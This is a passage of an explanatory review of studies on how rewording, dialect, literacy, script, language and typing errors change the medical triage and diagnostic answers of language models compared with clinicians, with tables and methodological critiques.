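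Different students judged the baseline and the rewrite, which biases the comparison the other way. If one student says yes to the baseline and another says no to the rewrite, they may simply disagree about the patient. The students often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement lowers the students' mutual information, while their more varied answers raise it. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

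### The students and colorful language

An appendix to MedPerturb suggests that the students reacted strongly to colorful language. The majority of students gave the same answer about managing at home as the majority of models for 38% of the cancer messages at baseline and 94% after the colorful rewrite. For the Reddit posts, agreement rose from 54% to 84%.

The models had almost always answered no to begin with, so most of that rise must have come from the students changing their answers. By this estimate, the share of cancer patients for whom the students recommended self-management fell from roughly 60% to roughly 6%. There were only 50 of these patients, but a shift this large is unlikely to be chance. It is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that human recommendations stayed mostly consistent when the style changed.

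The students may have been right to change their answers, because Llama-3-8B rewrote these messages freely. In one original message, a woman having chemotherapy says she felt lightheaded and almost fainted when she got out of bed, and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colorful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room, so a student who then says she shouldn't manage at home is partly answering a new question.

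The uncertain version of the same message changes even more. The patient says it could be nothing, suggests low blood pressure as a possible cause and asks whether to drink some water. On average, the two rewrites of tone made the texts about 45% to 60% longer, far more than the rewrites in the first MIT study did. With that much added text, the medical content probably did not stay the same.

### How much clinicians vary without any rewriting

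Neither MIT study gave the same clinician the same text twice, so neither measured how much a clinician's judgments of the same text vary. Other research suggests that they can vary considerably. Gyedu, Agbedinu and colleagues (2016), in *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, asked ten senior medical students and ten junior doctors to triage the same ten vignettes twice, a week apart. On a four-level urgency scale, the students chose the same level both times in 77% of cases and the doctors in 74%. Nearly all the differences were of one level.

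These trainees had not been taught to use the scale. In an earlier study cited by Gyedu and colleagues, nurses in Pakistan who had an hour of training on it gave the same answer again 87% of the time. Answers to a yes-or-no question would probably also vary less, because there are fewer options. Still, a clinician who changes an answer after a case is rewritten might have changed it without the rewrite.

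Answers to the same case vary more between clinicians than when one clinician answers repeatedly, and recent models' answers vary much less. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to answer each dilemma ten times. Even at a temperature of 1.0, the median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. When 25 physicians answered once each, neither option got more than 70% of the votes on 24 of the 50 dilemmas.

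Chandak and colleagues picked cases on which reasonable doctors differ, so their results overstate disagreement on ordinary cases. They also didn't reword the dilemmas, and a model that gives consistent answers to the same text may still change its answer when the wording changes. But their results show why it is unfair to compare a model's consistency with itself to the agreement between different doctors.

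### When the students read AI conversations and summaries

In MedPerturb, rewriting cases as conversations or summaries changed the students' advice but barely changed the models' average recommendations, the opposite of what researchers expected. After reading a summary instead of the original vignette, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often.

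The students also changed individual answers about 20% more than the models did. This figure is weaker evidence because some of the changes come from disagreement between different students. But that disagreement wouldn't consistently shift the advice towards staying at home, so the change in the averages is probably real.

Lost information is the most likely cause. One vignette describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy facial rash and includes a doctor's examination findings of greasy yellow scale on red patches with blurred edges, and white scale across the whole scalp. The simulated doctor asked seven questions, but none about the patient's age. The resulting summary omits his age and sex. It mentions the greasy yellow scale, but as something the patient noticed, and leaves out most of the other findings.

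The summary also includes a reassuring detail that is not in the vignette. The simulated patient was instructed to use only the information provided, but he said he had no known allergies or skin conditions, and GPT-4 included this in the summary. Someone who reads only the summary has somewhat less reason to send him to a clinic.

The researchers tested whether poor summaries explained the shift and found little sign of it. Summaries that shared more words with the original vignette received slightly more self-management advice (a correlation of 0.17), but they should have received less if poor summaries were the cause. Shared words are a crude measure, though, because a summary can repeat most of a vignette and omit the one finding that matters, as Gourabathina and colleagues point out.

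Conversation length had a clearer link to the students' advice. The more questions the simulated doctor asked, the less often the students recommended a visit (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers found the longer conversations more repetitive and suggest that repetition made the cases seem less urgent. The cases themselves may also have differed. The simulated doctor stopped asking once it was confident of a diagnosis, so a vague, slow-moving complaint could easily have taken more questions than an obvious emergency.

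A model that recommends tests for almost everyone will also recommend them when the examination findings are missing, so the models' consistency isn't necessarily a strength. The researchers set no reference labels, so we can't tell whether the students' advice got worse or the models' advice was too cautious throughout.

The result about the students is more worrying for hospitals, because doctors increasingly read AI summaries of patient records. An evaluation that used only models as readers would have missed this shift completely. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also found that missing information was the main problem with such summaries, based on feedback from a small number of physicians in one health system. Omissions are harder to notice than invented facts, because a reader has to know what should have been there.

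### Ten physicians and five models

*Sense and Sensitivity* is a larger and better-designed study. Gourabathina and colleagues assembled 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience read 2,454 of the versions, with three physicians reading each one, for a total of 7,356 annotations. As in MedPerturb, no physician saw two versions of the same case.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. They are newer than those in the first two studies but still well behind what patients use now. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

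The rewrites were also more careful. GPT-4o changed the patient's gender, removed it, or made the patient sound more emphatic or less certain. The researchers told it to add at most one or two emphatic or uncertain words per sentence. "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", which is odd English but gives a doctor no new symptom to consider. The researchers changed the tone only of the texts that patients had written, namely the Reddit posts and the cancer messages.

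The majority vote of three physicians on the baseline version of a case was the reference label for every version of that case. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three triage questions.

| | Baseline, all cases | Reddit posts, baseline → colorful | Cancer messages, baseline → colorful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | 88.1 → 83.1 | 89.9 → 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 89.9 → 79.8 | 90.8 → 80.5 |
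| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | 85.8 → 71.4 | 89.1 → 69.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | 86.1 → 80.8 | 91.4 → 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | 73.2 → 61.2 | 83.3 → 67.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | 69.5 → 64.2 | 85.6 → 87.2 |

On the baseline cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians. Under colorful language, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9, and the physicians and Llama-3.3-70B each lost about 5. After the uncertain rewrite, Llama lost 7.3 points on the Reddit posts, while the physicians lost 2.9.

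The models differed more from one another when gender was changed. Across all cases, GPT-4o, Llama and MedGemma lost between 2 and 3.5 points on average, close to the physicians' loss of about 2. Qwen lost 10.4 points and DeepSeek lost 15.0. Saying only that models are more sensitive than doctors would therefore leave out most of what the study found.

MedGemma was the most stable model, losing at most 3.6 points on any rewrite, but its baseline accuracy was poor. Giving every patient the most common answer would have been right about 84% or 85% of the time on each of the three questions, around ten points better than MedGemma.

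DeepSeek's accuracy on VISIT was 83% at baseline and between 59% and 62% after each of the four rewrites. The rewrites were very different, yet they lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, as in the first MIT study's diagnosis test. Here too, the researchers may have run or scored the baseline differently from the rewritten cases.

### Why the physicians' five points may be too many

The reference labels come from the physicians' own votes, which inflates their measured accuracy at baseline. Suppose each physician independently gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the majority answer of three physicians becomes the label. Each physician then matches the label 91% of the time, partly because they helped to set it. If three new physicians read the rewritten version, they match the old label only 88% of the time, even if the rewrite doesn't change anyone's answers.

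In this example, the scoring alone lowers the physicians' scores by about 3 points. Their scores actually fell by 1.9 to 2.4 points after the gender rewrites, so the changes of gender may not have affected their answers. The models had no part in setting the labels, so their losses don't include this penalty.

How much this matters in practice is unclear because two published figures conflict. Pairs of physicians reportedly agreed on 92.7% of their baseline answers. If so, each physician should have matched the majority at least 96% of the time, but the reported figure is 90.5%. If the 92.7% figure is correct, the penalty would be much smaller.

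Tone could still explain some of the physicians' loss under colorful language. Clinicians react to wording, at least when it carries a judgement. *Words Matter* and *When Words Shape Care*, two teaching papers for health professionals, describe a 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues on notes about a patient with sickle cell disease. Medical students and residents randomized to read a note with biased language, which called the patient a "sickler", were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. Neither a colleague's insulting label nor a patient's "really" changes how much pain the patient is in, though the label is a stronger cue.

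### Cases where the physicians' majority didn't change

To deal with rewrites that accidentally change the medical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases on which the majority of physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. They dropped between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. These are the average changes in accuracy over all four rewrites:

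| | Change on the remaining cases, in points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The researchers' summary lists DeepSeek's loss on VISIT as 12.5 points, but their detailed results list it as 22.5. The larger number fits the overall figure of 14.2, so 12.5 is probably a misprint.

In this test, the models changed their advice on cases where a panel of physicians didn't, and the effect was large for Qwen and DeepSeek. This makes it harder to argue that the models were only responding to real medical changes.

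The test can't show that physicians are more stable than models, because the researchers kept only the cases where at least two of the three physicians who read the rewrite agreed with the label. With cases chosen this way, the physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen far. If the researchers had instead kept only the cases where GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, its accuracy would not have changed, and the physicians would probably have scored lower.

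The researchers write that most of the models' losses remain nearly as large after this selection. Qwen's loss under colorful language only falls from 15.9 points to about 15. But GPT-4o's falls from 10.1 to about 5.4, based on the detailed results for the three questions, so almost half of its loss came from cases where the physicians' majority also changed. Some of those rewrites may have altered the case. Others probably involved borderline patients, on whom any two panels of doctors might disagree and any model's answer might change.

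Getting the same majority recommendation for both versions doesn't prove that they are medically equivalent either, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. A rewrite could make a patient sound slightly less ill without changing whether any of the three physicians would recommend a visit. A model that was only just recommending a visit might reasonably change its answer.

### Two added words

In one of the researchers' examples, a cancer patient has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week and asks whether this is a side effect of treatment or a sign of something else. The uncertain rewrite adds two words, so that the patient has "some" difficulty swallowing and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect.

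Most physicians wanted to see the patient and to order a test or referral, whichever version they read. GPT-4o, Qwen, DeepSeek and MedGemma recommended both for the original message and neither for the rewritten one, so by the physicians' standard the words "some" and "likely" led all four models to under-triage the patient. In both versions the patient has had a week of painful swallowing. Arguably, "some" makes the difficulty sound milder and "likely" invites the answer that it is only a side effect, but a side effect that makes it hard to eat during cancer treatment needs attention too.

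The same kind of rewrite had the opposite effect on the models' recommendations for someone with stomach pain after a spicy lunch. In the original, the patient thinks the lunch is probably the reason, but in the uncertain version it only "could be contributing". All five models then recommended a test or other resource that they hadn't recommended for the original, while the physicians saw no need for one in either version. The change is easier to justify here, because the rewrite weakened the patient's harmless explanation for the pain.

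The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they say nothing about how often such changes happen.

### Whether women got worse advice

The first MIT study left open whether women got less reliable advice on visits because of their gender or because of their illnesses. *Sense and Sensitivity* also helps answer this question, because Gourabathina and colleagues compared women and men before and after swapping every patient's gender.

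For most models and questions, the gap in accuracy between women's and men's cases was too small to distinguish from zero. MedGemma was the main exception, with accuracy on VISIT 8.5 points lower for women than for men. After the swap, when the women's cases described men, accuracy on those cases was still 5.5 points lower. If the model had been reacting to the word "female", the gap should have reversed. Most of MedGemma's gap therefore seems to come from the women's medical problems, which were harder for the model to judge, and little of it from the gender in the text.

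## The same illness told in a patient's own voice

Patients describe an illness in everyday words and mix the symptoms with worries about work, money or family. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had 1,000 exam cases retold in different voices to test how this affects a model's accuracy. All 12 models were less accurate when the patient told the story, by 9.6 percentage points on average. It is less certain that the voice itself caused the loss, because the retellings also differ in length, detail and how the researchers generated them.

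### How the researchers made and checked the retellings

The cases come from MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each describes a patient and offers a choice of answers about the diagnosis, the treatment or the next test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote three versions of every case:

- a clinical voice, in third-person medical prose;
- a socioeconomic voice, in which the patient talks about the illness alongside money and work;
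- a cultural voice, in which the patient refers to family and tradition and describes the body in metaphors.

The instructions banned demographic labels and stock phrases such as "my family insisted". A second model, which did not see those instructions, then listed every fact in the original case and checked whether each one appeared in the retelling in some form. The researchers regenerated any version that failed, and all 3,000 final versions passed.

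This audit checked for missing facts, so a retelling that added facts could still pass. According to the researchers' main judge model, 86% of the socioeconomic versions and 79% of the cultural ones added at least one clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy or an exposure, compared with 23% of the clinical versions. The patients' versions were also much longer, averaging 261 and 301 words against 117 for the clinical versions, and only about half of them gave the patient's age as a number.

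Three physicians (an attending with 20 years of experience, a resident and an intern) each rated the same 300 retellings and flagged no missing or altered facts. On average, they rated the clinical voice the most realistic (4.89 out of 5) and the cultural voice the least (4.19), but they hardly agreed on individual texts, and one physician gave every text a 5. The physicians didn't answer the exam questions themselves, so unlike *Sense and Sensitivity*, the study can't show whether doctors would also make more mistakes with the patients' versions.

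### Accuracy in the three voices

The models had 3 to 24 billion parameters, and two of them, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, had extra medical training. Each model gave one answer per question, without random sampling. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the clinical score minus the average of the two patient scores, in percentage points.

| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural | Loss |
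|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 14.3 |
| MedGemma-4B | 66.7 | 55.4 | 51.4 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.0 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 8.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.5 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 13.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52.2 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 7.2 |
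| Gemma-3-12B | 65.7 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.2 | 65.3 | 61.8 | 11.7 |
| Average | 63.5 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 9.6 |

The error rate rose from 36.5% to 46.2%, or about 26% more wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss in accuracy runs from 8.2 to 11.0 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy didn't drop any less on the patient retellings. The largest, Mistral-Small-24B, lost more accuracy than most of the small ones. With only 12 models, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit of size. The results are also weak evidence about the far larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for which there appear to be no published results on these retellings.

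Nor does the study show whether patients would get less care, because Singh and colleagues counted only right and wrong answers.

### The shopkeeper with dementia

One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers and has accused one of black magic. He is irritable and forgetful, struggles with money and can't find words. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, also called frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects behaviour and language.

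In the clinical version, the patient "denies" hallucinations, while in the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Singh and colleagues report the answers of 11 models, leaving out OpenBioLLM. Eight chose Pick's disease for the clinical version. Only two did for the cultural version, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for causing visual hallucinations.

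The researchers conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom, but this seems to be at most part of the explanation. Eight of the 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic version, where the patient says he "ain't seeing things" and his account is followed by the complete original vignette, which also rules out hallucinations.

The clinical retelling may also have made the question easier than it was in the exam. It turns the patient's rudeness into "social disinhibition" and his trouble with money into "executive dysfunction", terms that textbooks use for frontotemporal dementia. It also reduces his forgetfulness to a general mention of cognitive decline, although early memory loss would count somewhat against the correct answer. Singh and colleagues used the clinical retelling, not the exam's wording, as their baseline. If many clinical retellings make the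 questions easier in this way, the patient's voice does less harm than the 9.6-point difference suggests.

### Length, age, added details and memorised questions

The length of the retellings is unlikely to have caused the loss, which was 9.4 points for the shorter half and 9.8 for the longer half. However, this test mostly compares long texts with even longer ones, so long texts might still be harder for a model.

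A missing age explains a little of the loss. Each patient version that didn't give the age as a number added 2.1 points to the loss, but the loss was still 8.5 points in the 299 questions where both patient versions gave it.

The added details are a more serious worry, since an exposure or a self-prescribed drug can point to a different diagnosis. If they were responsible, retellings with more additions should have lost more accuracy, but they didn't, whichever of three judge models counted the additions. On the 344 questions where neither patient version contained more than one relevant addition, the loss was 9.4 points. The researchers couldn't test only cases with no additions, which would have been cleaner, because there were just eight by the strictest judge's count. When they also required a stated age, 106 questions remained and the loss shrank to 6.5 points, with a confidence interval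 from 2.6 to 10.5.

The models may also have memorised MedQA questions, which would help them most on the clinical version because its wording is probably closest to the original. The loss was 9.7 points on questions from MedQA's training set and 9.0 on questions from its test set, which developers are supposed to keep out of training. But only 139 questions came from the test set, which has been public since 2020, so the similar losses rule out only a large effect of memorisation.

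The exam question often changed too. Only 30% of the socioeconomic versions and 58% of the cultural ones kept it word for word. The shopkeeper's account ends with "What's going on with me?", which is vaguer than asking for the most likely diagnosis. Such changes to the question probably explain some of the loss. The researchers' best remedy was to have the model rewrite the patient's story as a vignette before answering. This also restores the original question, and they found that restoring it accounted for part of the benefit.

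### Patient stories that include the whole original case

Gemini sometimes added the full original vignette after the patient's story, as it did for the shopkeeper. Singh and colleagues used 84 such socioeconomic versions as a further test. These texts contained every original fact, but the models were still 6.8 points less accurate on them than on the clinical versions (confidence interval 3.2 to 10.6).

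Missing information can't explain that result. Either the patient's story distracted the models from facts they had been given, or the clinical retelling was easier than the original vignette. Testing the models on the original vignette alone would distinguish between these explanations. The researchers call the test suggestive because the 84 cases are not a random sample.

### What else differs between the voices

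None of the study's controls can remove two differences between the clinical voice and the patients' voices. The researchers generated the clinical voice at a temperature of 0.25 and the patients' voices at 0.90, which allows more unusual wording. The clinical voice is also in the third person, while the patients speak in the first. Either difference could make a text harder for a model, whatever the patient's background.

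A plain paraphrase of each case, generated at 0.90 and as long as the patients' versions, would show how much of the loss comes from the generation settings. Writing it in the first person would also remove the difference in grammatical person. Singh and colleagues didn't make such a paraphrase, and they describe their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings rather than to voice alone.

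These retellings only partly resemble real messages. Many people write long first-person accounts that mix symptoms with worries, but few write like the shopkeeper in the cultural version, who says that the names of things hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket".

### African American English

A study of a real dialect found much smaller effects on average. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 4,440 short health questions, each giving a symptom and asking whether to seek care. GPT-5 nano translated them into African American English, turning "I have had tremors for a week" into "I been having tremors for a week". A native speaker checked every translated phrase. GPT-5.2 (with its reasoning mode off), Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B then answered yes or no.

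The researchers also signalled race in other ways, such as a name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation. Across all these signals, including dialect, the three models recommended care to Black patients between 1.7% less often and 7.7% more often than to White patients. For dialect, the comparison was with the same questions in standard English. Dialect affected OLMo2 most, making it recommend care about 8% more often.

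Tonneau and colleagues don't report a flip rate for the dialect, so these averages could still hide many changes in opposite directions. They also had no reference labels, so it is unclear whether the extra recommendations were correct. A model also has far less to misinterpret in a question with one symptom than in a 300-word story.

The kind of signal mattered more than the race it suggested. In a smaller sample, GPT-5.2 recommended care in 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the signal. Repeating the same run changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

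Older models lost more accuracy on general exam questions in African American English. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* by Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science. A model translated the questions into African American English, and translating them back gave 93.7% equivalence in meaning, so translation errors may account for some of the loss. The test did not involve advice to patients.

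### Limited health literacy

In a survey published in 2006 and cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy (the ability to find and use health information). Patients at these levels may not know the name of their condition or which details a doctor needs.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports the largest effect, from a test of an antidepressant decision aid with simulated patients. The tool's top-ranked match was correct 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% of the time for those with limited health literacy. An error could take weeks to notice, because it usually takes six to twelve weeks to tell whether an antidepressant works.

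*DischargeSim* (2025), which simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital, found a milder problem. Models communicated better with high-literacy patients, but their factual accuracy hardly varied with literacy. Within one family, larger models tended to favour high-literacy patients more, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

Both studies used simulated patients, and neither shows how often a person with limited literacy would get the wrong advice about seeking care.

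### Informal spelling in Indian languages

The best evidence from real patients comes from India, where many people type their language in Roman letters, with no standard spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation. Models classified each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information, and the researchers compared the results with human labels. The table gives averages, in per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B.

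| | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies: correct label | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergencies: "non-emergency" | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergencies: "insufficient information" | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergencies: correct label | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergencies: "emergency" | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergencies: "insufficient information" | 12.8 | 25.2 |

Roman letters mostly made the models less likely to reach a decision. One woman asked in romanised Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o described her message as a general inquiry but labelled it "insufficient information". It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script as a "non-emergency".

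Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one organisation. Few of these would be emergencies mistaken for non-emergencies, because the models made that mistake less often when the message was in Roman letters. A request for more information can still delay urgent care, particularly if the patient doesn't reply.

People who type in Roman letters may also have different problems from people who use native script, so the researchers had GPT-4o translate the same 453 health prompts into both scripts. On a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, triage was still 5.4 points worse in Roman letters on average, and about 3 points worse for Claude.

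### The language of the question

Switching to another language can also change an answer. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tested Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on Arabic medical exam questions and machine translations of them into English. The model scored 50.8% in Arabic and 57.8% in English. Of the questions it got right in English, it got 29.6% wrong in Arabic. These figures imply that it also got about 10% of all the questions right only in Arabic, so changes in both directions partly cancel out in the seven-point difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.3% on the same Arabic exam and GPT-5.2 scored 71.0%, but without English scores we can't tell how much either loses in Arabic.

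*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models judged depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they read the same information in English rather than Chinese.

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest multilingual test. It covered 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 15 languages, with noise such as misspelled medical terms and switches between languages. Each reply was scored on how close its meaning was to that of the reply to the clean question. These scores are hard to interpret clinically, because two replies can be very similar overall and still differ on whether the patient should go to hospital.

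### Non-native English

No published study appears to examine how non-native English changes a model's advice about seeking care. The closest evidence concerns writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models 190,911 variants of real users' prompts that differed in fluency. The least fluent prompts got noticeably worse answers than the most fluent ones. The answers also mirrored the prompts' vocabulary and style, though they didn't copy misspellings.

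Medical answers could get worse in the same way, or a model could understand the symptoms and give the same advice in simpler words. The MIT group's random typos and stray spaces can't show which happens, because someone writing in a second language is more likely to use the wrong tense or an imprecise word for a pain.

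## Typing errors, sound-alike words and missing words

Language models handle most spelling mistakes well. In the broadest test on medical text, typos and sound-alike words left scores about the same or higher in two thirds of the comparisons, while deleting words lowered scores more. The more dangerous errors turn one correctly spelled word into another, because nothing in the word itself shows that it is a mistake.

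### How a model receives a misspelled word

A language model doesn't receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, and replaces each token with a number. Common words usually have a token of their own, while rare or misspelled words end up in pieces. A tokenizer might split one medical word like this, although the exact pieces vary between models:

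| Typed | Tokens |
|---|---|
| diabetes | diabetes |
| diabtes | di + abt + es |

One missing letter gives the model three unfamiliar pieces instead of one familiar token. The model can often recover the meaning anyway, because its training text contained many misspellings in much the same contexts as the correct words. The rest of the message also helps. If a patient writes that her "diabtes" got worse when she stopped taking metformin, she almost certainly means diabetes.

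In a 2024 test, GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed at 0.84 out of 1 even after three character changes. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives two likely reasons: the model processes words in pieces, and its training text is full of errors. Both explanations suggest that typos in rare words are riskier, since training text contains few examples of an obscure drug's name and even fewer of its misspellings.

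### How often people misspell health questions

*Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries* covers more than 100 million searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic website between 2011 and 2013. About 12% contained a spelling mistake, close to the 14% that Joshi and colleagues cite. When the researchers counted each distinct query once, the share was about 31%, probably because unusual queries are longer. They treated any word missing from their dictionary as a mistake, so some of the mistakes they counted may have been correctly spelled names.

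Missing letters account for around half of the misspellings in clinicians' notes, according to *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*. The MIT study's typo rule inserted or replaced letters but never removed them. Patients also spell medical words by ear. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* gives "byopsi" and "methastasis" as examples from online health posts.

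### Misspellings that produce another word

The misspelling "diabtes" can hardly mean anything other than "diabetes", but typing "decease" for "disease" produces a real word with a different meaning. A spellchecker may miss such errors, and autocorrect can create them. In *Texting Teens in Transition*, a study of text messages between nurses and teenagers, 37.5% of typing errors were a wrong but valid word, though only 16 messages contained any typing errors.

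A mistake in a drug name can produce the name of another medicine. *Safe and effective prescribing with dyslexia* describes a doctor who prescribed flucloxacillin, an antibiotic, instead of fluoxetine, an antidepressant. It also warns that hydroxocobalamin, a vitamin B12 injection, could be mistaken for hydroxychloroquine, which suppresses the immune system.

A model's advice should change when an error replaces one drug's name with another's. If a patient writes that she takes flucloxacillin, an antibiotic, for depression, the model should ask whether she has the right name, because she may mean fluoxetine.

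### Three kinds of error at three levels

Joshi and colleagues found that models were often robust, though they had expected them to be fragile. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small medical model that sorts text into categories. All three classified the emotion in a tweet and the disease in a medical abstract. The GPT and Llama models also answered a question about a medical note.

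The researchers damaged the text in three ways:

- typos, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%;
- sound-alike words, replacing 10%, 20% and 30% of the words;
- deletions, removing 10%, 30% and 50% of the words.

The paper describes the typo rate as a share of characters in one place and of words in another, so it is unclear how damaged the texts were. Either way, the texts with the higher typo rates were probably much more damaged than most real messages.

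Of 270 results, 38 improved, 113 were stable (a loss of less than 5% of the original score), 104 declined and 15 collapsed to less than half of the original score. But these results come from only 72 combinations of model, task, error and level, because the researchers scored each combination with three or four different measures. With one measure per combination, the results are:

| | Improved | Stable | Declined | Collapsed |
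|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 28 | 4 |

About 56% of results are stable or improved either way, but the share that improved falls from 14% to 7%. All four collapses came from deleted words.

Sound-alike words may be less safe than these results suggest. In the researchers' sample question, "did" became "deed" and "in" became "inn", which leaves the medical content intact. Changing a symptom or a drug would be a harder test. At the lowest level of damage, the models were more sensitive to errors in medical terms than in other words.

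The models also differed. The GPT model produced 34 of the 38 improvements and 12 of the 15 collapses in the full count, so its scores moved furthest in both directions. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how any one model will respond.

Damaging words in a text can also raise a model's score without improving its understanding. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the reference label "digestive system disease", but a model classified it as "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. When the researchers damaged the words "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected label. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so the model's first label was also correct, and its score improved because it missed the most important word in the text.

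### Why scores can stay stable while advice changes

These results don't contradict the studies in which rewording changed the advice, because none of the three tasks involved deciding whether a patient needs care. One of them, classifying the emotion in a tweet, isn't medical and supplied 108 of the 270 results. A disease classification is also less likely to change than triage advice, because an abstract usually mentions the disease several times, while a patient may mention a decisive symptom only once.

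A model's score can also stay stable while many of its answers change. If typos lowered a model's accuracy on 1,000 tweets from 80% to 77%, the result would count as stable, even if 130 correct answers had become wrong and 100 wrong ones had become correct.

The question-answering score is even less sensitive to a reversal of meaning, because Joshi and colleagues measured how many words a reply shared with the reference answer. "The patient should stop the drug" and "the patient should not stop the drug" share nearly all their words.

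In the MIT study, typos changed the advice about managing at home in 7% of cases, beyond the variation from re-running the same prompt. Both studies are consistent with models that usually understand misspelled text but sometimes change their answer on borderline cases.

Deletion removes information, so a lower score after half the words disappear is what one would expect from a human reader too.

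### Typing errors in newer models

In a test from October 2026, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a recent open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to answer clinicians' questions about 159 records of cancer trials. Their system, described in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, turns each question into a database query. They then reworded the questions without changing the correct answer.

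| What changed in the question | Change in accuracy, points | Accuracy before → after, % | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in a clinical word | −5.9 | 61.0 → 55.1 | 187 |
| All letters made lower case | −0.3 | 62.0 → 61.7 | 300 |
| Drug class written in shorthand | 0.0 | 67.9 → 67.9 | 81 |
| Drug called by its brand name | 0.0 | 61.6 → 61.6 | 86 |
| Disease name abbreviated | +1.3 | 59.2 → 60.5 | 76 |

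Lower case and abbreviations each changed the number of correct answers by one, while typing errors lowered it by a net 11. The researchers put a single error in an important word, which is a more demanding test than scattering typos through a long message.

Typos are also more likely to cause errors in a database query than in a conversation. If a misspelled drug name matches no record, the answer is empty or wrong, even if a person would understand the question. The system accepts close matches for most terms, but not for trial names, because one different character can identify a different study. These results therefore apply to the whole system and don't show how often Qwen3.8-27B would change its advice to a patient.

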